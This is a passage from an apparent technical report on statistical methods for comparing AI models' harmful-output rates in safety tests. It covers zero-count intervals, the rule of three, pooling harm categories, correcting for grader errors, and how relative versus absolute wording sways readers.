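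Simulation does not solve the problem of a zero count. *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* (Nakagawa, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate uncertainty by drawing many new datasets from the observed rates. If the observed rate is zero, every simulated count is zero. The method replaces each zero with 0.5, so the new model's simulated rate never varies. For 5 against 0, this gives a standard error of about 0.54 for the logarithm of the ratio, compared with 1.48 from the corrected formula. The resulting interval would be far too narrow.

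### Methods that need no correction

An exact method takes the total of five harmful outputs as fixed and calculates the probability of each possible split between the models. If the two rates are equal, each harmful output is equally likely to have come from either model, so the probability that all five came from the old one is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. Counting the opposite result as equally extreme doubles the probability, giving a P value of about 0.06. Fisher's exact test, which also accounts for the limited number of prompts, gives 0.062.

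The upper limit for the ratio comes from the same reasoning. If the true ratio is *r*, each harmful output comes from the old model with probability 1 ÷ (1 + r). When *r* is 1.09, the probability that all five come from the old model is 2.5%, so the exact 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.09. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression*, explain that the exact interval for a ratio of two rare-event rates always reduces to a calculation of this kind. Giving both models the same prompts would not help here, because all five of the old model's failures would be on prompts where the two models' results differ, and the exact paired test would use the same calculation.

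To calculate a *score interval*, the analyst takes each candidate value of the change and finds the pair of rates that best fits the data while differing by exactly that value. The analyst then calculates the standard error from those rates instead of the observed ones. To test "no change", for example, the analyst sets both rates to 0.5%. The standard error is then 0.45 percentage points, so the observed difference of one point is 2.24 standard errors from zero (P = 0.025). The interval contains every candidate value within 1.96 standard errors of the observed change. Miettinen and Nurminen's method does this for differences and ratios, and Koopman's does it for ratios.

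The table below adds three other methods. Newcombe's interval for the difference combines the score intervals for the two models' rates. The mid-P method is the exact method, except that it counts only half the probability of the observed result. A likelihood-ratio interval excludes the ratios under which the observed data would be much less probable than under the best-fitting ratio.

| Method | Measure | 95% interval | Includes no change? |
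|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | ratio | 0 to 1.09 | yes |
| Exact, mid-P | ratio | 0 to 0.82 | no |
| Score (Koopman) | ratio | 0 to 0.77 | no |
| Likelihood ratio | ratio | 0 to 0.47 | no |
| Newcombe | difference | 0.05 to 2.3 points | no |
| Score (Miettinen–Nurminen) | difference | 0.23 to 2.3 points | no |

"No change" is the same hypothesis on both scales, so the data can't establish an absolute change without also establishing a relative one. Newcombe's interval for the difference excludes no change, while the exact interval for the ratio includes it. The two score intervals agree with each other, so this conflict comes from the choice of method.

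The exact test keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for every possible total of harmful outputs. With a total of five, even the most lopsided split has a P value above 0.05, so no result can be significant. Because of this limit at every total, only about 1% of comparisons give a false alarm if both models truly fail on 0.5% of prompts. With the score test, about 5% do, as intended, but its false alarm rate is too high at some totals. A result of 4 against 0 would be significant (P = 0.045), although four harmful outputs all come from the same model by chance 12.5% of the time.

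Gillibert and colleagues recommend the likelihood-ratio interval, which stayed close to its nominal error rates as long as both groups had an expected count above 1. But they excluded every result with a zero count from their calculations. In a test of 500 prompts, a new model with a true rate below 0.2% has an expected count below 1, so the recommendation does not cover the case where the method gives its most optimistic result.

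For a result like 5 against 0, the developer should report the counts, the difference with a Newcombe or score interval, and an upper limit for the ratio. A point estimate of the ratio adds nothing, since it is either 0 or an artifact of the correction. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists reporting only the absolute difference among the current recommendations for studies with zero events. That is defensible, but it leaves out the evidence that the new model's rate is unlikely to be much above the old one's. The developer should choose the method before the test, because this result is significant under some methods and not others. If a false claim of improvement would be a serious mistake, the exact method is better.

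### How far the prior drives a Bayesian ratio

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for each model's rate before the test, and updates it with the counts. A common family of priors works like imaginary data added to those counts. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, adds one harmful and one harmless response for each model. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice when the analyst wants the prior to have little influence, adds half a response of each kind. The table gives the results for 5 harmful responses against 0 under these two priors and a weaker one.

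| Imaginary responses of each kind | Median risk ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | Average risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.12 | 0.004 to 0.85 | 1.0 point |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 0.04 | 0.0001 to 0.61 | 1.0 point |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0 to 0.23 | 1.0 point |

The median ratio changes about a thousandfold across the three priors, even though all of them look innocuous, while the average difference stays at one percentage point. The data show that the new model's rate is low but give almost no information about whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. Going from one to the other hardly affects the difference but changes the ratio by a factor of a thousand.

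These priors also give considerable weight to enormous changes. A developer whose past updates rarely changed the rate more than fourfold could put a prior on the ratio itself. Suppose this prior treats improvement and deterioration as equally likely and gives a 95% probability that the ratio is between 0.23 and 4.4. If the old model then produces 5 harmful outputs and the new one none, the median ratio is 0.42, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.34 and a 93% probability that the new model is better. This estimate is more believable than 0.0001, but it largely reflects the developer's own expectation, so readers need to see the prior and the result under at least one other prior.

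### No harmful outputs from either model

If each model answers 500 prompts and neither produces a harmful output, adding 0.5 to each count gives a risk ratio of 1, with an interval from 0.02 to 50. Adding 1 instead narrows the interval to 0.06 to 16. The correction would give a ratio of 1 here whatever the true rates were, so the ratio is not evidence that the models are equally safe.

If neither model produces a harmful output, testing more prompts does not narrow the interval for the ratio. With 5,000 harmless responses from each model, the corrected interval is still 0.02 to 50, while Newcombe's interval for the difference shrinks from 0.76 percentage points either way to 0.08. The test can therefore show that any change is small in absolute terms, but it can't rule out that the new rate is half or double the old one.

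Unequal numbers of prompts can create an apparent improvement. Suppose the old model gives 500 harmless responses and the new one gives 5,000. Adding 0.5 to every count produces a ratio of 0.10, an apparent 90% reduction, although neither model produced a harmful response. Cochrane notes that this fixed correction biases the result in one direction when groups differ in size. It also notes that a lower upper limit on risk in the larger group is no reason to think its risk is lower, because the investigators chose the group sizes. For two groups, a correction that Sweeting and colleagues studied in 2004 adds a number proportional to each group's size, which gives a ratio of 1 in this example.

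### What a clean test establishes

A test without harmful outputs does put a limit on the model's own rate. If the true rate is *p* and the responses are independent, all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate at which this probability is still 5% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately

**3 ÷ n**

If all n responses in a test are harmless, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For 500 harmless responses, the limit is 0.6%. Kaur calculates a limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, when a model produces no harmful outputs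 on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, and 0.14% for 2,100 prompts. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* presents a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6 ÷ n, or 0.88% for AdvBench.

The limit depends as much on the size of the test as on the model. A model with no harmful outputs in 250 has an upper limit of 1.2%, while one with three in 2,100 has an upper limit of 0.37%. Drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that did not occur in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make these effects look more common than they are.

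A test with no harmful outputs is more useful for a comparison when the developer already knows the old model's rate well. If a much larger test has put that rate at 2%, finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57% for the new model's rate and about 0.29 for the risk ratio. If the old model's rate is based on only five harmful outputs, it is too uncertain for this calculation.

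Kaur also reverses the question and asks how often a model with a given rate would pass without a single harmful output.

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A model that produces harmful outputs in 0.1% of its responses has a 59.4% chance of producing none in the 520-prompt test. Bringing that chance below 5% takes at least 2,995 prompts. A developer needs the same number of harmless responses to show that a model's rate is below a ceiling of 0.1%. For a ceiling of 1%, 299 harmless responses are enough, and seven of the eight public suites that Kaur examined have at least that many prompts. The probability that a model which passed has a rate of 0.1% is not the same as the 59.4%, because it also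 depends on how likely that rate was before the test.

### Why a clean test says little about a halving

Developers often claim to have halved a rate, so it matters whether a test with no harmful outputs can distinguish a rate from half that rate. A *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the result under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. A model with a rate of 0.1% produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts 59.4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% does so 77.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.594 ÷ 0.771 = 0.77, as Kaur calculates. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should then lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

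At higher rates the same test is much more informative. A run with no harmful outputs is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so the probability of the higher rate would fall from 50% to 7%. The number of harmless responses needed to shift the odds by a given factor is inversely proportional to the rate. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes 458 harmless responses when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 4,602 when both are ten times lower, and 46,049 when both are a hundred times lower.

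Kaur compares the evidence from a clean run with that from a single harmful output in 520 prompts. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, which moves the odds more than a clean run does. If they are 1% and 0.5%, one failure favours the *lower* rate, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. A clean run and a single failure are equally informative when the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower rate is half that.

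How much a developer needs to shift the odds depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The result must then shift the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 harmless responses if the two possible rates of harmful output are 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

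Searching harder for failures can be more efficient than adding prompts. Kaur gives an illustrative calculation for a red-team campaign, in which testers adapt their attacks as they go, that would elicit harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards the model being acceptable. It would take about 4,400 harmless responses to shift the odds as much between a harmful-output rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure shifts the odds only by a factor of 1.5. The developer therefore has to know both percentages, and estimating the one for unsafe models requires a model already known to be unsafe. A campaign of a hundred attempts counts as one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before it.

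These calculations assume independent responses. Families of related prompts make a clean result more likely at any given rate. If AdvBench consisted of 52 families of ten prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each, a model with a 0.1% rate would have a clean result about 70% of the time instead of 59.4%. The upper limit after a clean result would be about 0.82% instead of 0.57%. The 70% and 0.82% figures come from a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from family to family. Kaur prefers such a model to using a reduced "effective" number of prompts in the usual formula.

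The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how close the test prompts are to real attacks.

### Pooling categories that contain zeros

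Safety tests usually cover several kinds of harm, and a model can produce a fair number of harmful outputs overall but none in most categories. Suppose each model answers 200 prompts in each of five categories.

| Category | Old model, harmful | New model, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 6 | 3 |
| Weapons | 4 | 0 |
| Fraud | 2 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0 | 1 |
| Hate | 0 | 0 |

A common way to combine categories is the *inverse-variance method*, which calculates a ratio for each one and averages their logarithms, giving more weight to the more precise. Four of the five categories would need a correction first. The *Mantel–Haenszel method* avoids most corrections by adding up the counts before it divides:

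**pooled ratio = Σ(new harmful × old prompts ÷ all prompts) ÷ Σ(old harmful × new prompts ÷ all prompts)**

Each sum is taken over the categories, and "all prompts" means both models' prompts in that category. With equal numbers of prompts, the result is 4 ÷ 12. The method fails only if one model has no harmful outputs in any category.

*Peto's method* compares the new model's count in each category with the count expected if the harmful outputs were split evenly between the models. The new model produced 4 in total, 4 fewer than the expected 8. Dividing the difference, −4, by the total variance, 3.95, gives −1.01. Raising e to that power gives an odds ratio of 0.36, which is almost the same as the risk ratio at such low rates.

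| Method | Pooled ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance, 0.5 added where needed, Hate included | 0.47 | 0.17 to 1.33 |
| Inverse variance, 0.5 added where needed, Hate left out | 0.44 | 0.15 to 1.31 |
| Mantel–Haenszel | 0.33 | 0.11 to 1.03 |
| Peto | 0.36 | 0.14 to 0.97 |

The corrections pull the inverse-variance results towards 1, as Cochrane would predict. Its handbook advises against the inverse-variance method for rare events, based on simulations by Bradburn and colleagues (2007) and Sweeting and colleagues (2004). At event rates below 1%, both found that Peto's method was the least biased and most powerful when the groups were of similar size and the effects were not very large. In other conditions, Mantel–Haenszel without corrections, logistic regression and an exact method performed best.

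A safety test can easily meet the condition on group size but may not meet the one on effect size. When both models answer the same number of prompts and harms are rare, Peto's estimate of the odds ratio can hardly fall below e⁻², or about 0.135. It is about 0.13 for 5 harmful outputs against 0, and would be nearly the same for 50 against 0 with enough prompts to keep the rates low. A developer who expects to remove 90% of failures, an odds ratio of about 0.1, should therefore use Mantel–Haenszel, or an exact method if the new model produces no harmful outputs.

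Both methods estimate one common effect, which may not exist if an update fixes some kinds of harm and worsens others. *Applications of simple and accessible methods for meta-analysis involving rare events*, a later simulation study, favours versions that let the effect vary and use resampling to estimate how much it varies. Cochrane considers this variation secondary when data are sparse, because the main question is then whether there is any effect. In the example, the single Privacy failure could be due to chance or a new weakness, and no pooling method can show which.

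Simply adding up the results across categories is safe only if the two models have the same mix of prompts. *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* found two medical reviews that had pooled trials this way, and warns of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose the new model's failure rate is double the old one's, at 2% rather than 1% on easy prompts and 20% rather than 10% on hard ones. If 90% of the old model's prompts were hard but only 10% of the new model's were, the overall rate falls from 9.1% to 3.8%.

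### Categories where both counts are zero

Mantel–Haenszel ratios and Peto's method leave out categories like Hate, where neither model produced a harmful output. Cochrane defends this because such results don't show the direction or size of a relative effect. If the example had ten such categories instead of one, these two pooled ratios would not change. The inverse-variance ratio would rise from 0.47 to 0.63 if the analyst corrected the zero counts and included all ten categories, but only because each adds an artificial ratio of 1.

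Adding empty categories shrinks the average risk difference, as it should. With five categories, the new model produces 8 fewer harmful outputs in 1,000 prompts, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. With nine empty categories added, it produces 8 fewer in 2,800, or 0.29 points. A developer who reports the difference must therefore include the empty categories and say how many there are. Cochrane also says that when events are rare, the usual confidence intervals for the pooled difference are too wide and have little statistical power.

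Medical statisticians still disagree about whether to discard double-zero trials, which have no events in either arm. Of 54 reviews from 2008 to 2011 that contained such trials, 45 excluded them, according to *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses*. Wei and colleagues suggest keeping them, after finding that they affected the estimate in a reanalysis of COVID-19 data. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* shows that including them can, in extreme cases, turn a significant effect into a non-significant one. But its method adds a correction to every double-zero trial, so part of that change comes from the correction. In simulations for *A comparison of seven random‐effects models for meta‐analyses*, leaving out double-zero trials made no substantial difference.

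Some models need no correction. *ZIBGLMM* allows for a subgroup of studies with extremely low risk, which could suit a test in which some kinds of harm almost never occur. *Why add anything to nothing?* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2009) proposes the arcsine difference, which is defined for any counts, even if they are all zero. However, it can exaggerate the evidence from a single sparse table. For 5 harmful outputs against 0, its usual approximation gives a P value of about 0.002, compared with 0.06 from the exact test.

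Statistical programs handle zeros differently by default, so two analysts can get different pooled ratios from the same counts. The documentation for metafor, a package for the statistical language R, shows that its Mantel–Haenszel results differ slightly from those of three other programs for this reason. A developer should report which program they used and how it handled zeros, and run a second method to check whether the conclusion changes.

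No method can make up for too few harmful outputs. Cochrane reports that, in a sample of 4,177 rare-event analyses from its reviews, only 12% had enough power to detect a halving of the event rate, even after combining several trials.

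## How grading errors distort each measure

The calculations so far have treated every label as correct. In practice a grader misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones, and these errors affect the risk difference and the risk ratio differently. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its *specificity* is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmless, and one minus the specificity is its *false-alarm rate*. The rate the developer observes is, on average,

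**observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Chouldechova and colleagues give the same equation for attack success rates. When harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags, because almost all responses are harmless. A grader that misses 10% of harmful responses and flags 0.5% of harmless ones overstates any true rate below about 4.8% and understates any rate above it.

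### Effects on the difference and the ratio

If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

**observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference**

Statisticians call the factor in brackets *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. False alarms mostly cancel in the difference, but they don't cancel in the ratio:

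**observed ratio = (index × new rate + false-alarm rate) ÷ (index × old rate + false-alarm rate)**

Adding the false-alarm rate to the top and bottom of the ratio pulls it towards 1. If the grader raises no false alarms, the index equals the sensitivity and cancels, so missed harms don't change the ratio. The table applies both formulas to a true fall from 0.5% to 0.25%. The last column uses the earlier sample-size formula, with 80% power.

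| Grader | Observed rates | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.50% → 0.25% | 0.25 points | 0.50 | 9,400 |
| Misses half of harmful responses | 0.25% → 0.125% | 0.125 points | 0.50 | 18,800 |
| Flags 0.5% of harmless responses | 1.00% → 0.75% | 0.249 points | 0.75 | 22,000 |
| Makes both errors | 0.75% → 0.62% | 0.124 points | 0.83 | 69,800 |
| Flags 5% of harmless responses | 5.48% → 5.24% | 0.238 points | 0.96 | 141,000 |

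The grader in the third row catches every harmful response and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless ones, yet these false alarms make the halving look like a 25% reduction. They barely change the absolute difference, but they add random variation, so the developer needs more than twice as many prompts to detect it.

At low rates, the observed relative reduction is roughly the true one multiplied by the share of the old model's flags that are correct. In the third row, half of those flags are correct, so a true reduction of 50% appears as about 25%. A developer can estimate this share by having people review a sample of the flagged responses.

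The same distortion makes a model that has got worse look better than it is. If the true rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the rate measured with this grader rises from 1.0% to 1.5%, a ratio of 1.5. False alarms therefore make it easier to pass a non-inferiority test with a ratio margin.

### The MLCommons grader

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark uses a group of language models as its grader. Maple and colleagues report that it missed 16.4% of the responses that people had labelled harmful and flagged 37.9% of those labelled harmless. They had tuned it to miss few harmful responses, which tends to make a grader flag more harmless ones. Youden's index, which is 1 minus the two error rates, is 0.457, so a grader with these errors would shrink a true difference of 10 percentage points to 4.6.

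These error rates can't apply to the benchmark's own results. A grader that flags 37.9% of harmless responses and a larger share of harmful ones must flag at least 37.9% overall, but the observed rates were 18.65% under attack and 11.08% on plain prompts. Correcting the observed rates with the published error rates gives impossible true rates of −42% and −59%.

The likely explanation is that the labelled responses were harder to grade than the benchmark's. Maple and colleagues had people label 859 responses from 15 prompts, ten attacks and 12 systems. A specificity measured on one mix of responses may not hold on another. For example, if the grader flags 1% of clear refusals and 50% of borderline but harmless answers, its false-alarm rate is 38% when three quarters of the harmless responses are borderline and 11% when a fifth are.

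Maple and colleagues consider the grader stable enough for grades based on the ratio to a reference system, which they expect to remove part of the error common to all systems. The formulas show that a ratio cancels the error from missed harms but not from false alarms, which this grader made more often. The table assumes that the reference system's true rate of harmful outputs is 10%, and that the grader misses 16.4% of harms and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is consistent with the benchmark's overall rates.

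| True unsafe rate | True ratio to reference | Grade without errors | Observed ratio | Grade with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Excellent | 0.58 | Good |
| 5% | 0.5 | Very Good | 0.79 | Good |
| 20% | 2 | Fair | 1.42 | Good |
| 30% | 3 | Poor | 1.85 | Fair |

The systems stay in the right order, but a system that never fails gets the same grade as one that fails on a fifth of prompts.

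The resilience gap, the rise in the unsafe rate under attack, is a difference, so false alarms should distort it less, but only if the grader errs equally often on plain and jailbreak prompts. Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to grade. Suppose the true rate was 5% in both conditions and the grader missed 16.4% of harms in both. If the false-alarm rate then rose from 7.3% on plain prompts to 15.2% on jailbreak prompts, the grader would produce the published rates even though the attacks had no effect. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers can't rule it out because the published error rates are not broken down by condition.

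### Correcting the observed rates

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can solve the first equation for the true rate. The result is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests:

**corrected rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to model graders and derive a confidence interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the correction behaves in large samples.

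If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by Youden's index, so the developer mostly needs to know the sensitivity. To correct the ratio, the developer subtracts the false-alarm rate from both observed rates before dividing. The sensitivity cancels, but the developer has to know the false-alarm rate very accurately.

Suppose the grader flags five of 1,000 responses that people have labelled harmless. The estimated false-alarm rate is 0.5%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. The table shows the observed rates of 1.00% and 0.75% from the earlier example after correction for several false-alarm rates in that range, assuming perfect sensitivity.

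| False-alarm rate used | Corrected rates | Corrected difference | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.84% → 0.59% | 0.25 points | 0.70 |
| 0.5% | 0.50% → 0.25% | 0.25 points | 0.50 |
| 0.7% | 0.30% → 0.05% | 0.25 points | 0.16 |
| 1.16% | −0.16% → −0.42% | 0.25 points | meaningless |

A thousand human labels are enough to confirm the difference but not to estimate the ratio with any useful precision. Lee and colleagues' variance formula multiplies the uncertainty about specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) by the square of the harmless share, which is nearly 1 here. It multiplies the uncertainty about sensitivity by the square of the harmful share, which is nearly zero. People would have to label about 11,000 harmless responses to estimate the false-alarm rate as precisely as 22,000 prompts estimate the old model's observed rate.

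With that many labels, the developer could estimate the rate without the model grader. Lee and colleagues compare using human labels alone with using the same labels to correct the rate from an unlimited number of model-graded responses. By their condition, if the grader's sensitivity is perfect, the correction is more precise only when the false-alarm rate is below roughly the true rate. When both rates are 0.5%, the correction offers no advantage for the old model, and human labels alone would be more precise for the new one. Even on a benchmark of chatbot preferences, where the rates are much closer to one half, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than human labels alone.

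Several recent papers had too few labels or flags for the correction to work well. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity on one film dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-transaction agents, the grader flagged nothing in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects, so the correction had no flags to work with. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets a corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate. That is reasonable for a single rate, but in a comparison it would make a small improvement look like a 100% reduction.

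### Having people review the flags

For rare harms, having people check every flagged response is often cheaper than running more prompts. In the example, 9,400 prompts per model produce about 164 flags across the two models. If the reviewers are right, removing the false alarms restores the true rates, and the developer no longer needs 22,000 prompts per model.

Reviewers should also see some unflagged responses, without knowing which ones were flagged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which draws people towards agreeing with it. Reviewers also make mistakes. For the MLCommons benchmark, nine people labelled the same 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict, but a single person labelled the rest.

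Reviewing the flagged responses can't recover the harms that the grader missed. If the grader misses the same share for both models, the ratio is still right but the difference is too small. Checking whether the shares are equal is hard, because a grader that misses 10% of harms at a true rate of 0.5% leaves only about one harmful response in every 2,000 unflagged ones. The developer can instead test the grader on a separate collection of harmful responses, provided it misses those as often as it misses the harms in the original sample.

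### When the grader errs differently on the two models

All the formulas for comparisons assume that the grader has the same error rates on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful responses half the time and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. But the observed rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader raises more false alarms and misses fewer harmful responses on the second system. They cite a study of Claude 2.1 in which graders often mistook one of the model's safe behaviours for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows algebraically that unequal errors can also reverse the ranking of two attacks.

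When harm is rare, a small difference in the grader's false-alarm rate between two models can hide a real improvement. Suppose the true rate falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 0.75% because the new version carefully answers sensitive questions that the old one refused. Both versions then have an observed rate of 1.00%, so neither the difference nor the ratio shows the improvement. Unequal sensitivity can create the appearance of an improvement where there is none. If the new version's harmful responses are subtler and the grader catches 45% of them instead of 90%, the rate appears to halve although the true rate is the same.

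Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how much a fixed grader's errors vary between versions of coding agents. Three model graders each compared 20 pairs of versions on 250 programming tasks, and software tests determined which solutions worked. The graders tended to accept a larger share of failed solutions from more capable agents. The grader GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failures, depending on the agent. Unequal errors detectably distorted the measured change in 32 of the 60 comparisons. Eight comparisons showed a significant improvement that the software tests could not establish, but grading errors never turned a significant improvement into a significant decline. Judging harm differs from judging whether code works, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to safety graders, but safety graders could have the same weakness if better models write more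 convincing answers.

Correcting the new version's rate with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the estimated change from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li shows that the correction removes the shrinkage but divides the distortion from unequal errors by Youden's index. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, the index was typically about 0.2, which magnifies the distortion about fivefold. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case on biology questions where using one set of error rates for two models gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

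Fiedler recommends estimating Youden's index separately for each model and using separate error rates if the two values clearly differ. This check is too coarse for rare harms. In the example where the improvement disappeared, the index was 0.995 for the old model and 0.9925 for the new one, which look practically identical. The developer should compare the two false-alarm rates with the size of the change it hopes to measure.

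Another method, PPI++, did better in Fiedler's simulations. It uses human labels for a sample of each model's own responses. It starts from the harmful rate in that sample and adjusts it according to the difference between the grader's rate on all responses and its rate on the sample. Because each model has its own labels, unequal grader errors do not bias the comparison. However, PPI++ can require many labels. Lee and colleagues note that such methods need a labelled sample with the same share of harmful responses as the test, while the Rogan–Gladen correction also works with a set to which the developer has added harmful responses. At a rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 80 responses would usually contain no harmful ones. Even in Li's coding tasks, where failures were common, adding the grader's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation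 with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another alternative, a constrained maximum-likelihood method.

### Changing the grader between versions

A developer that takes the old model's rate from an earlier report may be comparing results from different graders. If the old grader had a false-alarm rate of 1% and the new one 0.5%, and both models had a true rate of 0.5%, the measured rate would fall from 1.5% to 1.0%, a reduction of a third.

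Changing the grader's instructions can have a similar effect. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave model graders differently worded safety policies and asked them to judge the same records of AI agents' actions. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when they repeated the same test. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one reversed 32% to 71%, almost always from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so ordinary test responses would probably show fewer reversals. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess reversals when only the wording changed. Reversals in opposite directions can partly cancel in an average rate, but those caused by a more lenient policy do not, so a new model graded under that policy looks safer.

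The developer should therefore regrade the old model's responses with the new grader and instructions. Some developers also have the grader mark a fixed set of human-labelled responses at every release. Li points out that this check can reveal a change in the grader but not new mistakes the grader makes on the new model's responses, so people still have to label some of those responses.

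## Wording the result, and checking someone else's

Medical researchers have measured how strongly readers react to relative and absolute wordings of the same result, and the main reporting standard for clinical trials now recommends giving both figures.

### How readers respond to each wording

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, combined 35 studies in which health professionals or members of the public saw the same risk or risk reduction in different formats. The studies used different rating scales, so the review expressed each effect in standard deviations. Readers rated a relative reduction 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive than the equivalent absolute one (95% interval 0.51 to 0.81). If ratings are normally distributed, that gap puts the average rating of the relative version above about 75%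 of the ratings of the absolute version. Readers also rated the relative reduction 0.41 standard deviations larger (0.03 to 0.79). The estimated difference in understanding was close to zero (0.02), but its interval of −0.39 to 0.43 includes moderate differences in either direction.

The review also covered the number needed to treat, which is one divided by the risk difference. For a fall from 2% to 1% it is 100, meaning one fewer harmful output per 100 responses. Readers understood this format less well than a relative reduction (by 0.73 standard deviations) or an absolute one (by 0.42), so a developer who uses it should also give the two rates.

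Cochrane's reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality, partly because the studies measured ratings and not what people did afterwards. None of the studies included policy makers, and the literature search ended in October 2007.

A later study, *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, uses the rates from this report's main example. In it, general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take medication to prevent a cardiovascular death in the next ten years. When the question described a 50% lower risk, 68% of them said yes (90 of 132). When it described a rise in the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% did (25 of 136). The second version counted survivors instead of deaths and also revealed the baseline, so the results don't show which change put the doctors off, but developers who publish harmless rates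 make the same changes together.

People also seem to like relative figures. In *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects on Patient*, an online pilot trial with 770 participants, 51% preferred the relative reduction to five absolute formats. But preference is a poor guide to accuracy. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* reports a later trial about statins and cites a review of comparisons in which readers also learned the baseline risk. Those readers judged the effect more accurately from the percentages of people affected with and without treatment than from the relative reduction.

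All of this research is about medical choices, and none tested readers of AI safety claims. Engineers and regulators may react less strongly than patients, but the Cochrane review found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers, so professional training may not help much.

### Giving both measures

Medical journals use the CONSORT standard for reports of randomised trials, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the guide to its current version. Under the CONSORT (2025) checklist, a trial report should give, for each outcome, the number of participants analysed, the number with available data, the result in each group, and the effect with a measure of its precision. For yes-or-no outcomes, it should give both the absolute and the relative effect.

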